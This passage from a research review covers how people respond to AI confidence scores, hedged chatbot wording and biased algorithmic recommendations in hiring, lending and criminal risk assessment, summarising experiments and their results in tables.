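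But the final decisions were no more accurate. Working alone, the workers were right 65% of the time and the model 75%, and the workers were less accurate than the model in every confidence band. On high-confidence cases they already mostly agreed with the model, so there was little to gain from trusting it more. On low-confidence cases the model was often wrong, but the workers found those cases hard too. The researchers had tried to give some workers an advantage by training a version of the model without marital status, which the workers could still see, but this lowered the model's accuracy by only one percentage point.

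With only 36 people in each group, the experiment could have missed a small improvement. *Engaging with AI* (2025) reports a more encouraging result. People who saw the AI's confidence followed the AI more when it was right and less when it was wrong. Still, Zhang and her colleagues' explanation is a matter of arithmetic and applies to any confidence score. Relying on the machine according to its scores improves decisions only if the person is better than the machine on some cases and the scores identify those cases.

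### When people also know the accuracy

Users often see several figures at once. In *When Confidence Meets Accuracy*, Rechkemmer and Yin (2022) used the speed-dating task from the earlier research on stated accuracy. They told 1,224 people that a model was either 60% or 90% accurate and showed them a confidence score for every prediction. Half the participants saw only scores between 50% and 80%, and the rest saw only scores above 80%. After 20 dates, people learned that the model had been right on either 55% or 95% of them. For each date, they also estimated the probability that the model's prediction was right.

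The table gives the effects during the second half of the task, when people knew the model's record. They are given as Cohen's *d*, the difference between two groups' averages divided by the standard deviation.

| Measure | High rather than low confidence | Stated 90% rather than 60% | Observed 95% rather than 55% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belief that predictions are right | 0.56 | 0.27 | 0.45 |
| Agreement with the model | none detected | 0.15 | 0.35 |
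| Switching to its answer | none detected | 0.19 | 0.75 |
| Self-reported trust | none detected | 0.10, possibly chance | 0.77 |

In the experiment, the model's confidence changed what people believed about its predictions but had no detectable effect on how they used them. Rechkemmer and Yin suggest several reasons. People may treat accuracy as a fact and confidence as only an estimate. They may switch to the model's prediction only when their belief in it passes some threshold, which a modest rise may not reach. Or the effect on belief may be partly an artefact, because people saw a score between 0 and 1 and then had to give their own estimate on the same scale.

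I think the range of scores better explains why confidence affected switching in the census experiment but not here. Rechkemmer and Yin think that scores have more influence when people have no other information about performance, but that doesn't fit very well, since the census workers learned after every case whether the model had been right.

Each census worker saw scores from the whole range and could compare cases, whereas each speed-dating participant saw only high scores or only low ones. The speed-dating experiment therefore tested whether people follow a more confident model, not whether they favour a model's more confident answers. Some of its participants had also just learned that a model with scores above 80% was right only 55% of the time, which gave them good reason to ignore the scores. Even so, *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026), a study of people answering questions with AI help,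 also found that confidence did not strongly predict switching.

### Scores that are too high or too low

Modern neural networks tend to be overconfident, and users may not notice. In *Overconfident and Unconfident AI Hinder Human-AI Collaboration*, Li, Yang and colleagues (2024) asked 126 people to say whether photos came from New York, Chicago or San Francisco. The AI adviser was right 70% of the time for everyone, but its average confidence was 60%, 70% or 80%, depending on the group. After ten practice photos without feedback, most people thought the scores were about right, and only 29% of those with the underconfident adviser and 26% of those with the overconfident one recognised the problem.

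People could hardly have done better, since they never learned which answers were correct. But the scores still influenced them, and they adopted the overconfident adviser's suggestions 70% of the time, the calibrated one's 57% and the underconfident one's 40%. The calibrated adviser raised their accuracy by 11.9 percentage points, compared with 7.2 for the overconfident adviser and 6.5 for the underconfident one.

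In a second experiment, the researchers told another 126 people whether their adviser was overconfident, underconfident or well calibrated, and gave them feedback during practice. About three-quarters of those with a miscalibrated adviser then described it correctly. But they lost trust in the predictions themselves, which were as accurate as before, when ideally they would only have adjusted the scores by ten points. They adopted 46% of the overconfident adviser's suggestions, compared with 59% for the calibrated one. People followed wrong advice less often but also rejected right advice more often, and their accuracy did not detectably improve.

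The warning may have been too strong, since its example was an AI that is 90% confident but right 70% of the time, a gap twice as large as the real one. But that can't be the whole explanation, because people with the underconfident adviser also trusted its predictions less, even though they had read that such an AI is better than its scores suggest.

With enough feedback, people can learn to correct the scores themselves. Li and Steyvers (2026), in *Learning to Trust*, showed 200 people a cloud of coloured dots for one second, followed by an AI's answer about which colour had the most dots and its confidence in that answer. Participants judged whether the answer was right and immediately found out. The colours were equally common, so participants could rely only on the score. The table shows how often they judged correctly.

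| Scores | First 10 trials | Last 10 of 50 trials |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 62% | 86% |
| Overconfident | 55% | 87% |
| Underconfident | 62% | 88% |
| Reversed (low scores on right answers) | 42% | 69% |

Li and Steyvers describe this learning with a simple equation:

log-odds of perceived accuracy = *b* + *w* × log-odds of the confidence score

Here *b* is a person's baseline trust and *w* is their sensitivity to the score. After each trial, both shift in proportion to the gap between what the person expected and what happened. The log-odds of a probability *p* are log(*p*/(1 − *p*)), which is zero at 50%, so only *b* matters when the score is 50%. People began with a *b* of about 0.6, meaning they expected an answer scored at 50% confidence to be right about 65% of the time. By the end, *b* had fallen to −1.9 (13%) for the overconfident AI and risen to 2.5 (92%) for the underconfident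 one.

Reversed scores were much harder. People had to make *w* negative to use them, and 44% of participants in that group failed to learn the pattern. Their sensitivity ended up near zero on average, so they had stopped using the scores without discovering that they could read them backwards.

These conditions were favorable for learning. The scores separated right from wrong answers so well that an ideal observer could have judged 97% of the answers correctly, and people received immediate feedback, which is rare in lending.

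Calibrating confidence scores makes them more accurate but may not change people's behaviour much. In *Does Calibration Affect Human Actions?*, Nizri, Azaria and colleagues (2025) tested this with 150 people who decided whether to cancel outdoor plans because of a rain forecast, and 175 who decided whether to approve loans. Calibration cut the average error in the scores from 9 percentage points to less than 1 for rain, and from 6 to less than 1 for loans. Neither people's trust ratings nor the correlation between their decisions and the predictions changed noticeably. The original errors were fairly small, so the results don't rule out a benefit for badly overconfident systems.

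A different adjustment did strengthen the correlation. According to prospect theory, a psychological account of decisions under risk, people treat a probability *p* as if it were

w(*p*) = *p*^γ / (*p*^γ + (1 − *p*)^γ)^(1/γ)

With γ at 0.71, which earlier research estimated for Americans, people perceive a reported 90% as 79% and a reported 10% as 17%. Nizri and colleagues therefore exaggerated the calibrated scores to cancel this effect, showing roughly 90% when the true probability was 80%. People's decisions then followed the predictions more closely, though their trust ratings still didn't change.

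People who follow advice more closely don't necessarily make better decisions, and exaggerating confidence scores means showing people inaccurate numbers. Nizri and colleagues cite a 2022 study by Vodrahalli and others in which exaggerated confidence made people's final answers more accurate, but in the city-photo experiment it made them less accurate. Exaggeration presumably helps when people would otherwise give good advice too little weight, and hurts when they already give it enough. Li and colleagues also warn that a company could inflate scores to steer users towards choices that harm them.

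### What readers infer from a chatbot's wording

Chatbots don't usually display a confidence score, so users have to judge an answer by how it reads. The underlying language model assigns probabilities to its possible answers, which researchers can use to measure its confidence. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) compared this measure with readers' confidence in the answers. Their 301 participants read answers from GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 and GPT-4o, which are now several generations old, and estimated the probability that each answer was right.

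The models' internal confidence separated right from wrong answers fairly well, with an AUC between 0.75 and 0.78. For people who read the models' ordinary explanations, the AUC was only 0.59 to 0.60, not much better than guessing. Readers also generally overestimated how accurate the answers were. Longer explanations made them more confident but didn't help them tell right answers from wrong ones.

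So the models contained useful information about their own errors that readers didn't see. Steyvers and colleagues offer two possible reasons. Developers train chatbots on which answers people prefer, and people may prefer long, confident ones. Alternatively, once a model has produced an answer, it may generate the text that best fits that answer, which tends to be an argument for it.

The researchers then had the models begin their explanations with phrases such as "I am not sure", "I am somewhat sure" or "I am sure". Readers were more confident in an answer when the wording was more confident. When the analysis kept only the cases where the wording matched the model's internal confidence, readers' estimates of whether the model was right were better calibrated and better at separating right answers from wrong ones. But as in the census experiment, a better sense of when to doubt the model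 did not make people's own answers more accurate. Few of them knew the subjects of the multiple-choice questions, and when they overruled the model they were right 33% of the time, compared with 39% for the model on the same questions.

Words also express probability imprecisely. *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024) measured how often people relied on answers with different openings. The rate was 4% for "I'm not sure, maybe it's" and 96% for "I am certain it's", which seems sensible. But it was 52% for "I'm pretty sure it's" and 84% for "I'm pretty confident it's", although few speakers would intend much difference between them. The rate was 68% for "I would answer it's", which makes no claim to certainty.

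Newer models still have this problem. *Humans and LLMs Diverge on Probabilistic Inferences* (2026) cites 2025 research in which reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, were typically overconfident, and more so when they reasoned for longer. Honest wording could also help only to a limited extent. *Hallucinations Undermine Trust* (2026) puts the AUC of language models' confidence at about 0.70 to 0.85 on realistic factual questions. In one example, a model with a 25% error rate would have to withhold more than half of its correct answers to reduce that rate to 5%. A chatbot that hedged instead of withholding answers would express doubt about many correct ones.

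### Hedges that prompt people to check

A hedge may be more useful to someone who can look up the answer. In *I'm Not Sure, But*, Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024) asked 404 people eight difficult yes-or-no medical questions and let them use any source. Most participants also saw answers from an AI search engine, which was wrong on four of the eight. For some, half the answers began with a first-person hedge such as "I'm not sure, but it seems". Others saw impersonal hedges such as "It's not clear, but it seems".

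| Group | Final answers matching the AI's | Final answers right |
|---|---|---|
| AI, no hedges | 80.9% | 63.9% |
| AI, impersonal hedges | 77.6% | 67.9% |
| AI, first-person hedges | 74.8% | 72.8% |
| No AI | 58.4% | 74.2% |

Only first-person hedges made a statistically significant difference compared with no hedges. This is limited evidence that they work better than impersonal hedges, because a direct comparison of the two found no significant difference in agreement or accuracy. People shown impersonal hedges agreed with hedged answers 71% of the time and unhedged ones 85%, a larger drop than in the first-person group. First-person hedges also made people less willing to use the system again.

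The researchers placed the hedges at random, so hedged answers were no more likely to be wrong than others. Yet the hedges helped people more on wrong answers than they hurt them on right ones. When the AI was wrong, people in the first-person group reached the right answer 52% of the time if its answer was hedged and 44% if it wasn't. When the AI was right, they did so 89% of the time with a hedge and 92% without. This is probably because some people checked an answer when they saw a hedge, and checking tends to confirm right answers and expose wrong ones. People in the first-person group reported searching the internet themselves for 34% of hedged answers and 23% of unhedged ones.

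Even with hedges, many people still accepted wrong answers, and people who had no AI did at least as well as any group that had it. This comparison puts the AI at a disadvantage, because Kim and colleagues chose questions so that it would be wrong half the time. A chatbot that hedged mainly when it was likely to be wrong should lead people to spend less effort checking correct answers, but they did not test one.

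## Does learning that a system is biased lower people's trust in it?

A confidence score helps a loan officer decide which predictions to doubt, but it doesn't show her whether the model makes more mistakes about women than about men. She might learn that from an audit, a news report or the approval rates in her branch.

People who know that a system discriminates generally say they distrust it. Lima and colleagues (2025), in *Lay Perceptions of Algorithmic Discrimination in the Context of Systemic Injustice*, asked 716 people about algorithmic discrimination in hiring. Participants considered it largely unfair and said they wouldn't trust the algorithm to make hiring decisions. But all of them judged a discriminatory algorithm, so their answers don't show how much more they would have trusted a fair one.

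Experiments that do make this comparison have mostly measured perceived fairness, outrage or willingness to choose the system, rather than trust. People can think a system is unfair and still expect it to serve them well, particularly if it favours them. Most of the systems are also fictional, so they are only as biased as the researchers describe them to be.

### Unequal error rates and a failed test

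Wang, Harper and Zhu (2020), in *Factors Influencing Perceived Fairness in Algorithmic Decision-Making*, compared how bias against groups and a bad result for the participant affect perceived fairness. They told 579 workers on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online jobs, about an algorithm for awarding the site's Masters qualification, which gives access to better-paid tasks. Some workers saw a table in which the algorithm's error rates were almost the same for every group, such as 6.4% for men and 6.3% for women. The others saw 2.6% for men and 10.7% for women, along with gaps by age and race. If there are as many men as women, both algorithms are about equally accurate overall, so the second table added bias without making the algorithm noticeably less reliable. Each worker then received a randomly assigned pass or fail and answered six questions about the fairness of the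 process.

Unequal error rates lowered perceived fairness by 0.40 points on a seven-point scale, and failing lowered it by 1.03. The table shows the ratings the researchers' regression predicts for workers who had expected to pass.

| | Equal error rates | Unequal error rates |
|---|---|---|
| Passed | 4.9 | 4.5 |
| Failed | 3.9 | 3.5 |

Workers who passed a biased test rated it as fairer than workers who failed an unbiased test rated theirs. Workers who were sure they deserved to pass had some reason to rate the algorithm lower when they failed, since it had apparently made a mistake. But workers who had expected to fail also gave lower ratings when they failed, which looks more like self-interest.

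Wang and colleagues tested only one set of unequal error rates, so their study doesn't show that people always care more about their own result than about bias. Larger gaps might have mattered more. The table also left out what kind of mistakes the algorithm made. A high error rate for women could mean that it failed women who deserved to pass, or that it passed women who didn't.

Workers reacted more strongly to the unequal error rates if they also read that an outside company had built the algorithm, or that the organisation published details of how it worked. Wang and colleagues suggest that openness may lead people to expect more fairness.

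People can also judge bias by results that reveal little about it. In *Artificial fairness?*, an experiment on police decisions, participants thought a decision was less biased if it turned out well, whether or not an algorithm was involved.

### What people give up for a fairer model

Making a model fairer sometimes makes it less accurate. Gaba, Kaufman and colleagues (2023) studied this trade-off in *My Model is Unfair, Do People Even Care?* by asking 1,326 people which of two investment models they would trust with money. Participants saw each model's past returns for men and for women. One model paid both genders the same, while the other favoured one gender but had a higher average return. For example, the fair model might return 50% to everyone, and the biased one 40% to men and 80% to women. The average return represented accuracy, and the researchers told participants that more accurate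 models earned more.

Overall, men chose the fair model 35.9% of the time and women 48.7%, but the choice depended heavily on whom the bias favoured.

| Investing for | Biased model favours | Men choosing the fair model | Women choosing the fair model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Themselves | their own gender | 17.3% | 26.1% |
| Themselves | the other gender | 49.6% | 68.5% |
| A client | their own gender | 35.0% | 41.6% |
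| A client | the other gender | 41.7% | 58.4% |

The first row is the clearest evidence that some people will accept a lower return for fairness, because the biased model there always offered the participant a higher one. In the second row, the fair model was often more profitable for the participant, so it is hard to tell whether people chose it out of principle or self-interest. Because participants didn't know the client's gender, the biased model was the better bet for the client, but they still avoided it more often when it was biased against their own gender.

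Gaba and colleagues didn't establish why men and women differed. When participants explained their choices, women said more often than men that they had compared the gaps between the genders. Wang and colleagues cite a survey with a similar result, in which men were more likely than women to favour making a criminal-risk algorithm as accurate as possible over reducing its racial disparities.

People were also more likely to choose the fair model when the bias was larger. In a second experiment with 410 people, the fair model returned 50% and the biased model returned 60% on average. When the biased model returned 55% to one gender and 65% to the other, so that both did better than under the fair model, only 25.7% of people chose the fair model. When it returned 35% and 85%, 58.0% chose the fair model.

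A false label could also make people avoid a fair model, and many people judged bias more by the label than by the returns. In a third experiment, 209 people saw the returns as bar charts, some with the warning "This robot is unfair to a specific gender". Without a warning, 38.0% chose the fair model. This rose to 54.2% when the warning was on the biased model and fell to 25.4% when it was on the fair one, although anyone could have checked the warning against the bars.

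These choices are closer to reliance than to trust as Lee and See define it. They were also hypothetical, and participants received the same payment whatever they chose, so they may have been more generous than they would be with their own savings.

### The same discrimination by an algorithm and by a person

Bonezzi and Ostinelli (2021), in *Can algorithms legitimize discrimination?*, found that people are less likely to see bias when an algorithm makes the decisions that produce gender or racial disparities. They argue this is because people think algorithms ignore individual characteristics and apply the same rules to everyone.

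A disparity doesn't prove bias, so it can be reasonable to draw different conclusions from the same disparity depending on who made the decisions. But an algorithm can apply the same rule to every applicant and still be unfair. For example, Amazon abandoned a recruitment algorithm that put women at a disadvantage by marking down résumés containing phrases such as "women's chess club captain".

The belief that ignoring people's traits guarantees fairness also seems to affect how people want designers to prevent bias. According to Brookings' *Perceptions of algorithmic criteria*, people consider hiring algorithms procedurally fairest when the algorithms ignore protected traits such as race and sex. Such an algorithm can still discriminate through a proxy, which is information that correlates with a protected trait. For example, postcode often correlates with race.

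In *Algorithmic Discrimination Causes Less Moral Outrage than Human Discrimination*, Bigman, Wilson and colleagues (2022) explicitly told participants that a technology company hired almost no women because its application screener systematically gave women lower ratings. The screener was either a self-learning algorithm or a human resources (HR) specialist. Among 770 people in the main experiment, outrage averaged 61 out of 100 for the algorithm and 73 for the specialist. The difference was smaller, about a quarter of a standard deviation, in a roughly representative British sample of 1,503 people.

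Bigman and colleagues attribute the gap in outrage to people thinking that algorithms are less motivated by prejudice than humans are. In the main experiment, participants rated the algorithm's prejudice at 59 out of 100 and the specialist's at 75, and this difference statistically accounted for the whole gap. But a score of 59 hardly suggests that people think algorithms have no motives at all. Participants may also have been rating the prejudice of whoever built the algorithm.

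A follow-up study with 783 people tested the explanation more directly by varying what participants read about the programmers. The ratings ran from 1 to 7.

| Who discriminated | Perceived prejudice | Outrage |
|---|---|---|
| HR specialist | 5.10 | 5.85 |
| Algorithm from a company hostile to women | 5.05 | 5.83 |
| Algorithm, programmers not mentioned | 4.20 | 5.52 |
| Algorithm from an egalitarian company | 3.79 | 4.96 |

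Outrage rose and fell with perceived prejudice, as the explanation predicts. However, participants may have disliked the sexist company and extended that dislike to its product.

The next experiment avoided this problem by leaving out the programmers, and its results fit less well. Some of its 737 participants read that the algorithm formed tastes and opinions like a human being, and the others read that it was a computational tool. The first group rated it as more prejudiced (60 out of 100, against 46), but outrage averaged 52 in both groups. Bigman and colleagues infer that the humanlike description must also have reduced outrage in some way they didn't identify, which cancelled out the effect of perceived prejudice.

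It is also uncertain whether people generally think algorithms are less prejudiced than humans. Surdel, Bigman and Ferguson (2022) reported the opposite in *People See Algorithms As More Sexist Than Humans*. Across four studies with 1,252 people, participants thought an algorithm was more motivated by sexism than a person who committed the same discriminatory act. The reversal is puzzling, especially because Bigman worked on both projects. In the policing experiment, people saw about as much bias in decisions that involved an algorithm as in those that didn't.

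Among 155 employees of Norwegian technology firms, outrage averaged 6.16 out of 7 for a biased algorithm and 6.60 for a biased person. The gap was wider among those who said they knew more about AI, so ignorance of how algorithms work is not a good explanation for it.

A company doesn't necessarily escape blame by using an algorithm. In another of Bigman and colleagues' experiments, 458 people rated their outrage at a company that screened applicants with either an algorithm or a person, before and after reading that it had discriminated. Before reading about the discrimination, they were more outraged at the company that used an algorithm (24 out of 100, compared with 11 for the company that used a person). The discrimination raised outrage less for the company with the algorithm, but the final ratings were 65 for that company and 60 for the other, a difference that could be due to chance.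 But when people judged two discriminating companies side by side, they evaluated the one with the algorithm slightly less negatively.

Bonezzi and Ostinelli found that people who see less bias in algorithmic disparities are also more ready to endorse stereotypes and less willing to act against the outcome. Bigman and colleagues found no sign of greater stereotyping when they asked participants whether men are statistically better at maths. Average agreement was about 20 out of 100 whether an algorithm or a person had discriminated. But this was a single exploratory question, and the participants already knew that the screener had marked women down, so they had less need to explain the disparity by differences in ability.

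### Do members of the disadvantaged group react more strongly?

Black Americans start out more likely than White Americans to consider algorithms unfair. *Like Human, Like Algorithm* (Sarial-Abi and Giannetti, 2026) cites a 2018 Pew survey in which 45% of Black respondents and 25% of White respondents considered financial algorithms unfair. For criminal justice algorithms, the figures were 61% and 49%.

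There is less evidence that people react more strongly when a particular system is biased against their own group. In the Mechanical Turk study, women saw an error rate for women that was four times the rate for men, but unequal error rates didn't lower women's fairness ratings detectably more than men's. The error rate was also higher for workers over 45, and they didn't react detectably more strongly than younger workers. Women did react more strongly than men to failing, but the study tested 22 differences between groups in how they reacted, so one or two could easily have appeared by chance. The study was also too small to rule out moderate differences.

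People who might suffer from bias also tend to see less of it in algorithmic decisions. Bonezzi and Ostinelli found this among members of stigmatised groups as well as in the general population. *For Me or Against Me?* studied people who had received an unfavourable decision that may have involved discrimination. They thought the decision fairer, and reacted less negatively, if it came from an AI.

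Someone who expects discrimination from people may have good reason to try an algorithm. *Biased Humans, (Un)Biased Algorithms?* (Pethig and Kroenung, 2022) found that women were more willing to have an algorithm evaluate them when the alternative was a man. But participants in *Artificial Intelligence Can’t Be Charmed* (2022) believed that an AI would allocate resources more impartially than a person, and most still preferred a person.

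Sarial-Abi and Giannetti studied how people respond to different causes of discrimination against their own group. Participants read about a company, hospital or university whose algorithm had disadvantaged people like them, and some also read why. Scores run from 1 to 7, and higher scores mean a more favourable response to the organisation.

| Case | Participants | Cause | Score with this cause | Score with no cause given |
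|---|---|---|---|---|
| Facial recognition at a hospital | 366 Black Americans | unrepresentative training data | 3.24 | 4.04 |
| Car insurance prices | 380 Black Americans | a proxy | 1.81 | 2.34 |
| University course offers | 422 women | historical facts about the group | 4.66 | 4.11 |

Each experiment also included people who read that the algorithm had favoured their group, so only about half the participants contributed to the scores in the table.

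Sarial-Abi and Giannetti think people object most when an algorithm seems to sort individuals into social categories as a prejudiced person would. Using historical facts also means treating a woman according to what other women have done, though it may seem more objective. The researchers worry that people's milder reaction to this could help legitimise discrimination. Since they recruited only members of the disadvantaged group, their experiments can't show whether other people would have reacted less strongly.

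A general explanation of algorithmic bias may have less effect than one about a specific system. Lima and colleagues told some participants that algorithms learn from past human decisions and repeat the biases in them, but this made little or no difference to how participants viewed discriminatory hiring algorithms. The effect of information about historical injustice in hiring depended on race. White participants, whose group the study portrayed as advantaged, became more negative about the algorithm.

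People also disagree about which algorithms are biased. *Laypeople's Attitudes Towards Fair, Affirmative, and Discriminatory Decision-Making Algorithms* (2025) compared attitudes towards fair algorithms, discriminatory ones, and affirmative ones, which favour marginalised groups to counter existing disadvantage. Liberals and members of racial minorities rated affirmative algorithms as positively as fair ones, while conservatives and members of the dominant racial group rated them as negatively as discriminatory ones. Participants disagreed partly over which groups, if any, are marginalised. A developer who corrects a disparity could gain the trust of some users and lose the trust of others.

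### One biased system or algorithms in general?

Using a biased system may lower people's opinion of it without changing their view of algorithms in general. *Michael is better than Mehmet* (2024) gave 260 people recommendations from a simulated hiring algorithm, and half of them used a biased version. They rated it less fair, less objective and worse at its job than the others rated the unbiased version. The two groups' attitudes towards algorithms in general did not differ detectably.

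When the researchers asked, only 54 of the 130 people with the biased algorithm said they had noticed the bias. So the lower ratings don't show that most people recognised discrimination. Some may just have thought the algorithm was recommending the wrong applicants.

Losing trust only in the biased system is an example of what Lee and See call specificity, and it seems sensible. The result may also reflect how brief the experiment was, since one session with an unfamiliar tool is unlikely to change attitudes people have formed over years. A chatbot might be different because the same system does many jobs. People expect an AI to be about as good at one task as at another, so a user who learns that a chatbot favours men when it ranks job applicants might also start to doubt its medical advice.

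## Do people follow biased recommendations?

People who say they wouldn't trust a discriminatory algorithm may still choose the applicants it recommends. Wilson, Sim and colleagues (2025), in *No Thoughts Just AI*, tested this by asking 528 people in the United States to shortlist job applicants with advice that favoured one race.

For each job, participants had four minutes to read five résumés and pick three people to interview. Four applicants were qualified and one was not. Two of the qualified applicants were White, and the other two were Black, Asian or Hispanic, depending on the participant's group. The researchers chose work histories of similar quality and signalled race through names and memberships, such as a post in a Black student union. Anyone who picked three qualified applicants had to choose two of one race and one of the other.

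Each participant did this for four jobs, the first without advice. The other three came with neutral, moderately biased and severely biased recommendations, in random order. The researchers simulated the recommendations, but based the moderate bias on how often three real language models preferred White applicants. The severely biased AI recommended both applicants of one race and neither of the other. For some participants, the researchers reversed the bias.

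| AI's recommendations | People favoured White applicants, high-status jobs | People favoured White applicants, low-status jobs |
|---|---|---|
| None | 49% | 41% |
| Neutral | 49% | 54% |
| Usually favoured White applicants (74–77%) | 75% | 70% |
| Usually favoured the others (74–77%) | 25% | 23% |
| Always favoured White applicants | 90% | 85% |
| Always favoured the others | 9% | 14% |

People choosing between applicants showed no detectable racial preference when the AI gave neutral advice or none. When its advice was moderately biased, they favoured White applicants about as often as the AI did. Their choices differed detectably from the recommendations only when the bias was severe, and even then they mostly followed the AI.

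The task made the advice easy to follow because the qualified applicants were about equally good, so participants could use the recommendation as a tie-breaker. A recruiter might resist more if the AI passed over a clearly stronger applicant. The researchers also had to discard 429 of 1,955 otherwise usable decisions because of an error in how often the AI recommended each group.

### Bias that no single case reveals

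A biased shortlist can look ordinary, because even a fair system will sometimes recommend two White applicants. A recruiter has to see many shortlists before she can tell that a system does so too often, but participants saw only one shortlist at each level of bias.

The University of Washington's *People mirror AI systems' hiring biases, study finds* (2025) interprets the 90% figure as a sign that even if people noticed the bias, noticing it wasn't enough to cancel it. But people may simply have disagreed with one recommendation in ten, regardless of bias. If so, an AI that favoured White applicants 74% of the time would lead people to favour them about 69% of the time (0.74 × 0.9 + 0.26 × 0.1), which is not far from the observed 75%. Wilson and colleagues asked participants about the quality and importance of the advice but not whether they had noticed any bias, so the experiment can't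 distinguish people who missed the bias from people who saw it and followed the advice anyway.

A low opinion of the AI did little to stop people from following it. When it recommended only non-White applicants for high-status jobs, participants who rated its recommendations as poor were still about 45 percentage points less likely to favour White applicants than they were without advice. Participants who called the recommendations unimportant changed their choices by only 4 points on average when severe bias matched the stereotype linking White people with high-status jobs, but by 49 points when it ran against the stereotype. Wilson and colleagues suggest that people spot a familiar bias more easily. This analysis was exploratory, and participants gave one rating for all the advice they had seen, including the neutral shortlist.

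Wilson and colleagues report that participants in *Michael is better than Mehmet*, the earlier experiment with a simulated hiring algorithm, relied on recommendations less if they noticed the bias. This is some evidence that noticing bias reduces reliance, although those who noticed it may have been more attentive or more sceptical to begin with.

### Advice that matches the user's prejudice

A recruiter might also follow biased advice because she agrees with it. *Michael is better than Mehmet* describes earlier work by Alon-Barkat and Busuioc on *selective adherence*, which means following an algorithm's advice only when it fits one's stereotypes.

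Wilson and colleagues could distinguish prejudice from simple copying because their AI's bias ran in both directions. If participants had followed the advice out of prejudice in favour of White applicants, they should have resisted advice biased the other way. For high-status jobs, they followed severely biased advice about 90% of the time in either direction. On average, participants associated White people with high status on an implicit association test, which infers associations from how quickly people sort words and pictures. But neither their test scores nor their stated beliefs about race helped to predict their choices. People can evidently copy a bias they don't share, although participants who saw race mentioned on several résumés may have taken more care than usual to be fair.

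In *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues (2024) told people about the AI's bias. They recruited 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany, who each chose one applicant from each of 12 pairs. The applicants were real people who had earlier done timed arithmetic or decided how much of a loan to repay. Some professionals had no AI. Others had a "fair" AI that ignored gender and nationality, or a "generic" one that used both, favouring men strongly and Germans somewhat. The researchers warned people with the generic AI that relying on it might lead them to discriminate, and showed them how much weight it gave each trait.

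The professionals followed the generic AI as often as the fair one. This may be partly because they earned more if the applicants they chose did well, and the generic models were more accurate, at about 91% compared with 85%. In follow-up interviews and workshops, participants said they would put their company's interests above their own view of fairness.

Before seeing any applicants, 60% of participants said they preferred Germans, and people in each country tended to favour their compatriots. The fair AI reduced gender bias in participants' choices but not nationality bias. Gaudeul and colleagues conclude that people overrode the fair AI to suit their own preferences. The same group could therefore pass on bias from a biased AI and reintroduce their own when the AI was fair.

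People don't always follow an AI's recommendations. In the hiring experiment reported in *Applying XAI to an AI-based system for candidate management to mitigate bias* (2022), participants who received no recommendations selected many candidates of a foreign race. People were less likely to choose such a candidate when the AI recommended them. The paper attributes this to algorithm aversion. If that is right, an employer can't assume that its recruiters will interview more minority candidates if the AI recommends more of them.

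### When reviewers add bias of their own

The European Union's AI Act requires human oversight of AI systems to reduce risks to fundamental rights, including discrimination. Oversight protects people only if reviewers correct a system's biases without adding their own. *Disparate Interactions* (Green and Chen, 2019) tested whether people use the same advice differently for different groups.

In one study, 554 online workers estimated the risk that real criminal defendants, if released before trial, would fail to appear in court or be arrested again. Each worker judged 25 defendants on a scale from 0% to 100%. About half of the workers, chosen at random, also saw a risk score from a model trained on age, offence type and criminal record. The model did not use race, but the workers could see each defendant's race.

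People who saw the score and people who didn't judged the same pool of 500 defendants, so Green and Chen could calculate how much the score influenced estimates for each defendant. Their measure is like the weight of advice, except that it compares the two groups' average estimates instead of one person's first and second answers.

| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Influence of scores below people's own estimates | about 0.6 | about 0.6 |
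| Influence of scores above people's own estimates | 0.68 | 0.54 |
| Estimates above the score | 30.0% | 22.0% |
| Estimates below the score | 29.2% | 37.2% |

People were equally willing to lower their estimates for Black and White defendants, but a high score raised estimates 25.9% more strongly for Black defendants. When people deviated from the score, they went above it more often for Black defendants and below it more often for White defendants.

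Part of this was a response to race itself. High scores influenced people more when the defendant was Black, even after Green and Chen accounted for criminal record. But race had no detectable effect on people's departures from the score once the analysis included defendants' records. People raised their estimates for defendants with more arrests, convictions and missed court dates, which were more common among the Black defendants. The score already reflected most of these facts, so people were counting them twice. A reviewer who treated every defendant's record the same way could therefore still widen the racial gap.

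The percentages make the effect sound larger than it was. On average, high scores raised estimates by 7.5 points for Black defendants and 6.3 points for White ones. This difference was not statistically significant in an analysis that treats each defendant as one case, but it was when Green and Chen analysed every prediction separately.

Whether human review did harm also depends on what would replace it. Green and Chen defined a false positive as a predicted risk of 50% or more for a defendant who caused no problems. The false positive rate was 17.7% for people without the score, 14.8% for people with it and 10.1% for the score alone. Seeing the score lowered people's rate for defendants of both races, closing about 39% of the gap to the model in each case. Among people who saw the score, the rate was still 18.3% for Black defendants and 9.0% for White defendants.

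The workers could not tell how fair the score was. Their fairness ratings were not detectably related to the difference between the score's false positive rates for the Black and White defendants they saw, although 25 cases is a small sample for judging this.

In a second 2019 study, *The Principles and Limits of Algorithm-in-the-Loop Decision Making*, Green and Chen found racial bias in how people used risk scores for both pretrial release and lending. The bias appeared in every presentation of the score they tested.

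Evidence from real courts suggests something similar but is harder to interpret. Green and Chen cite research in which judges in Broward County, Florida, punished Black defendants more harshly than White ones for crossing into a higher risk category. They also cite an analysis in which judges' use of a risk score in Kentucky increased racial disparities, but their first paper cites another Kentucky analysis that found no effect. *Man and machine* (2026), a review of AI in judicial decisions, reports a 2024 study by Stevenson and Doleac in which race predicted judges' departures from algorithmic advice at sentencing, as did age, employment and marital status. Judges see facts that the records leave out, so these correlations can't establish that race caused the departures.

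### Errors that outlast the advice

A user who works with a biased system for long enough might learn its rule and apply it without the system. The hiring and risk-score experiments couldn't test this because people never returned to working alone after receiving advice. *Humans inherit artificial intelligence biases* (Vicente and Matute, 2023) describes three experiments designed to test it. The bias was a systematic error about one kind of image, unrelated to demographic groups.

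Participants diagnosed a fictitious disease from pictures of dark and light cells. For half the participants, a sample was positive if most of its cells were dark, and for the others, if most were light. When dark cells indicated the disease, the AI's labels were correct except on samples with 40% dark cells, which it always labelled positive. In the first experiment, with 169 students, those who saw the AI's labels misclassified an average of 2.21 of the ten samples that the AI mislabelled, compared with 0.69 among those who worked alone.

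The other two experiments, with 199 and 197 people online, took the AI away or introduced it partway through. The table shows how often people misclassified the samples on which the AI was always wrong.

| Experiment | Group | First phase | Second phase |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | AI, then alone | 35% | 18% |
| 2 | Alone throughout | 6% | 5% |
| 3 | AI, then alone | 37% | 33% |
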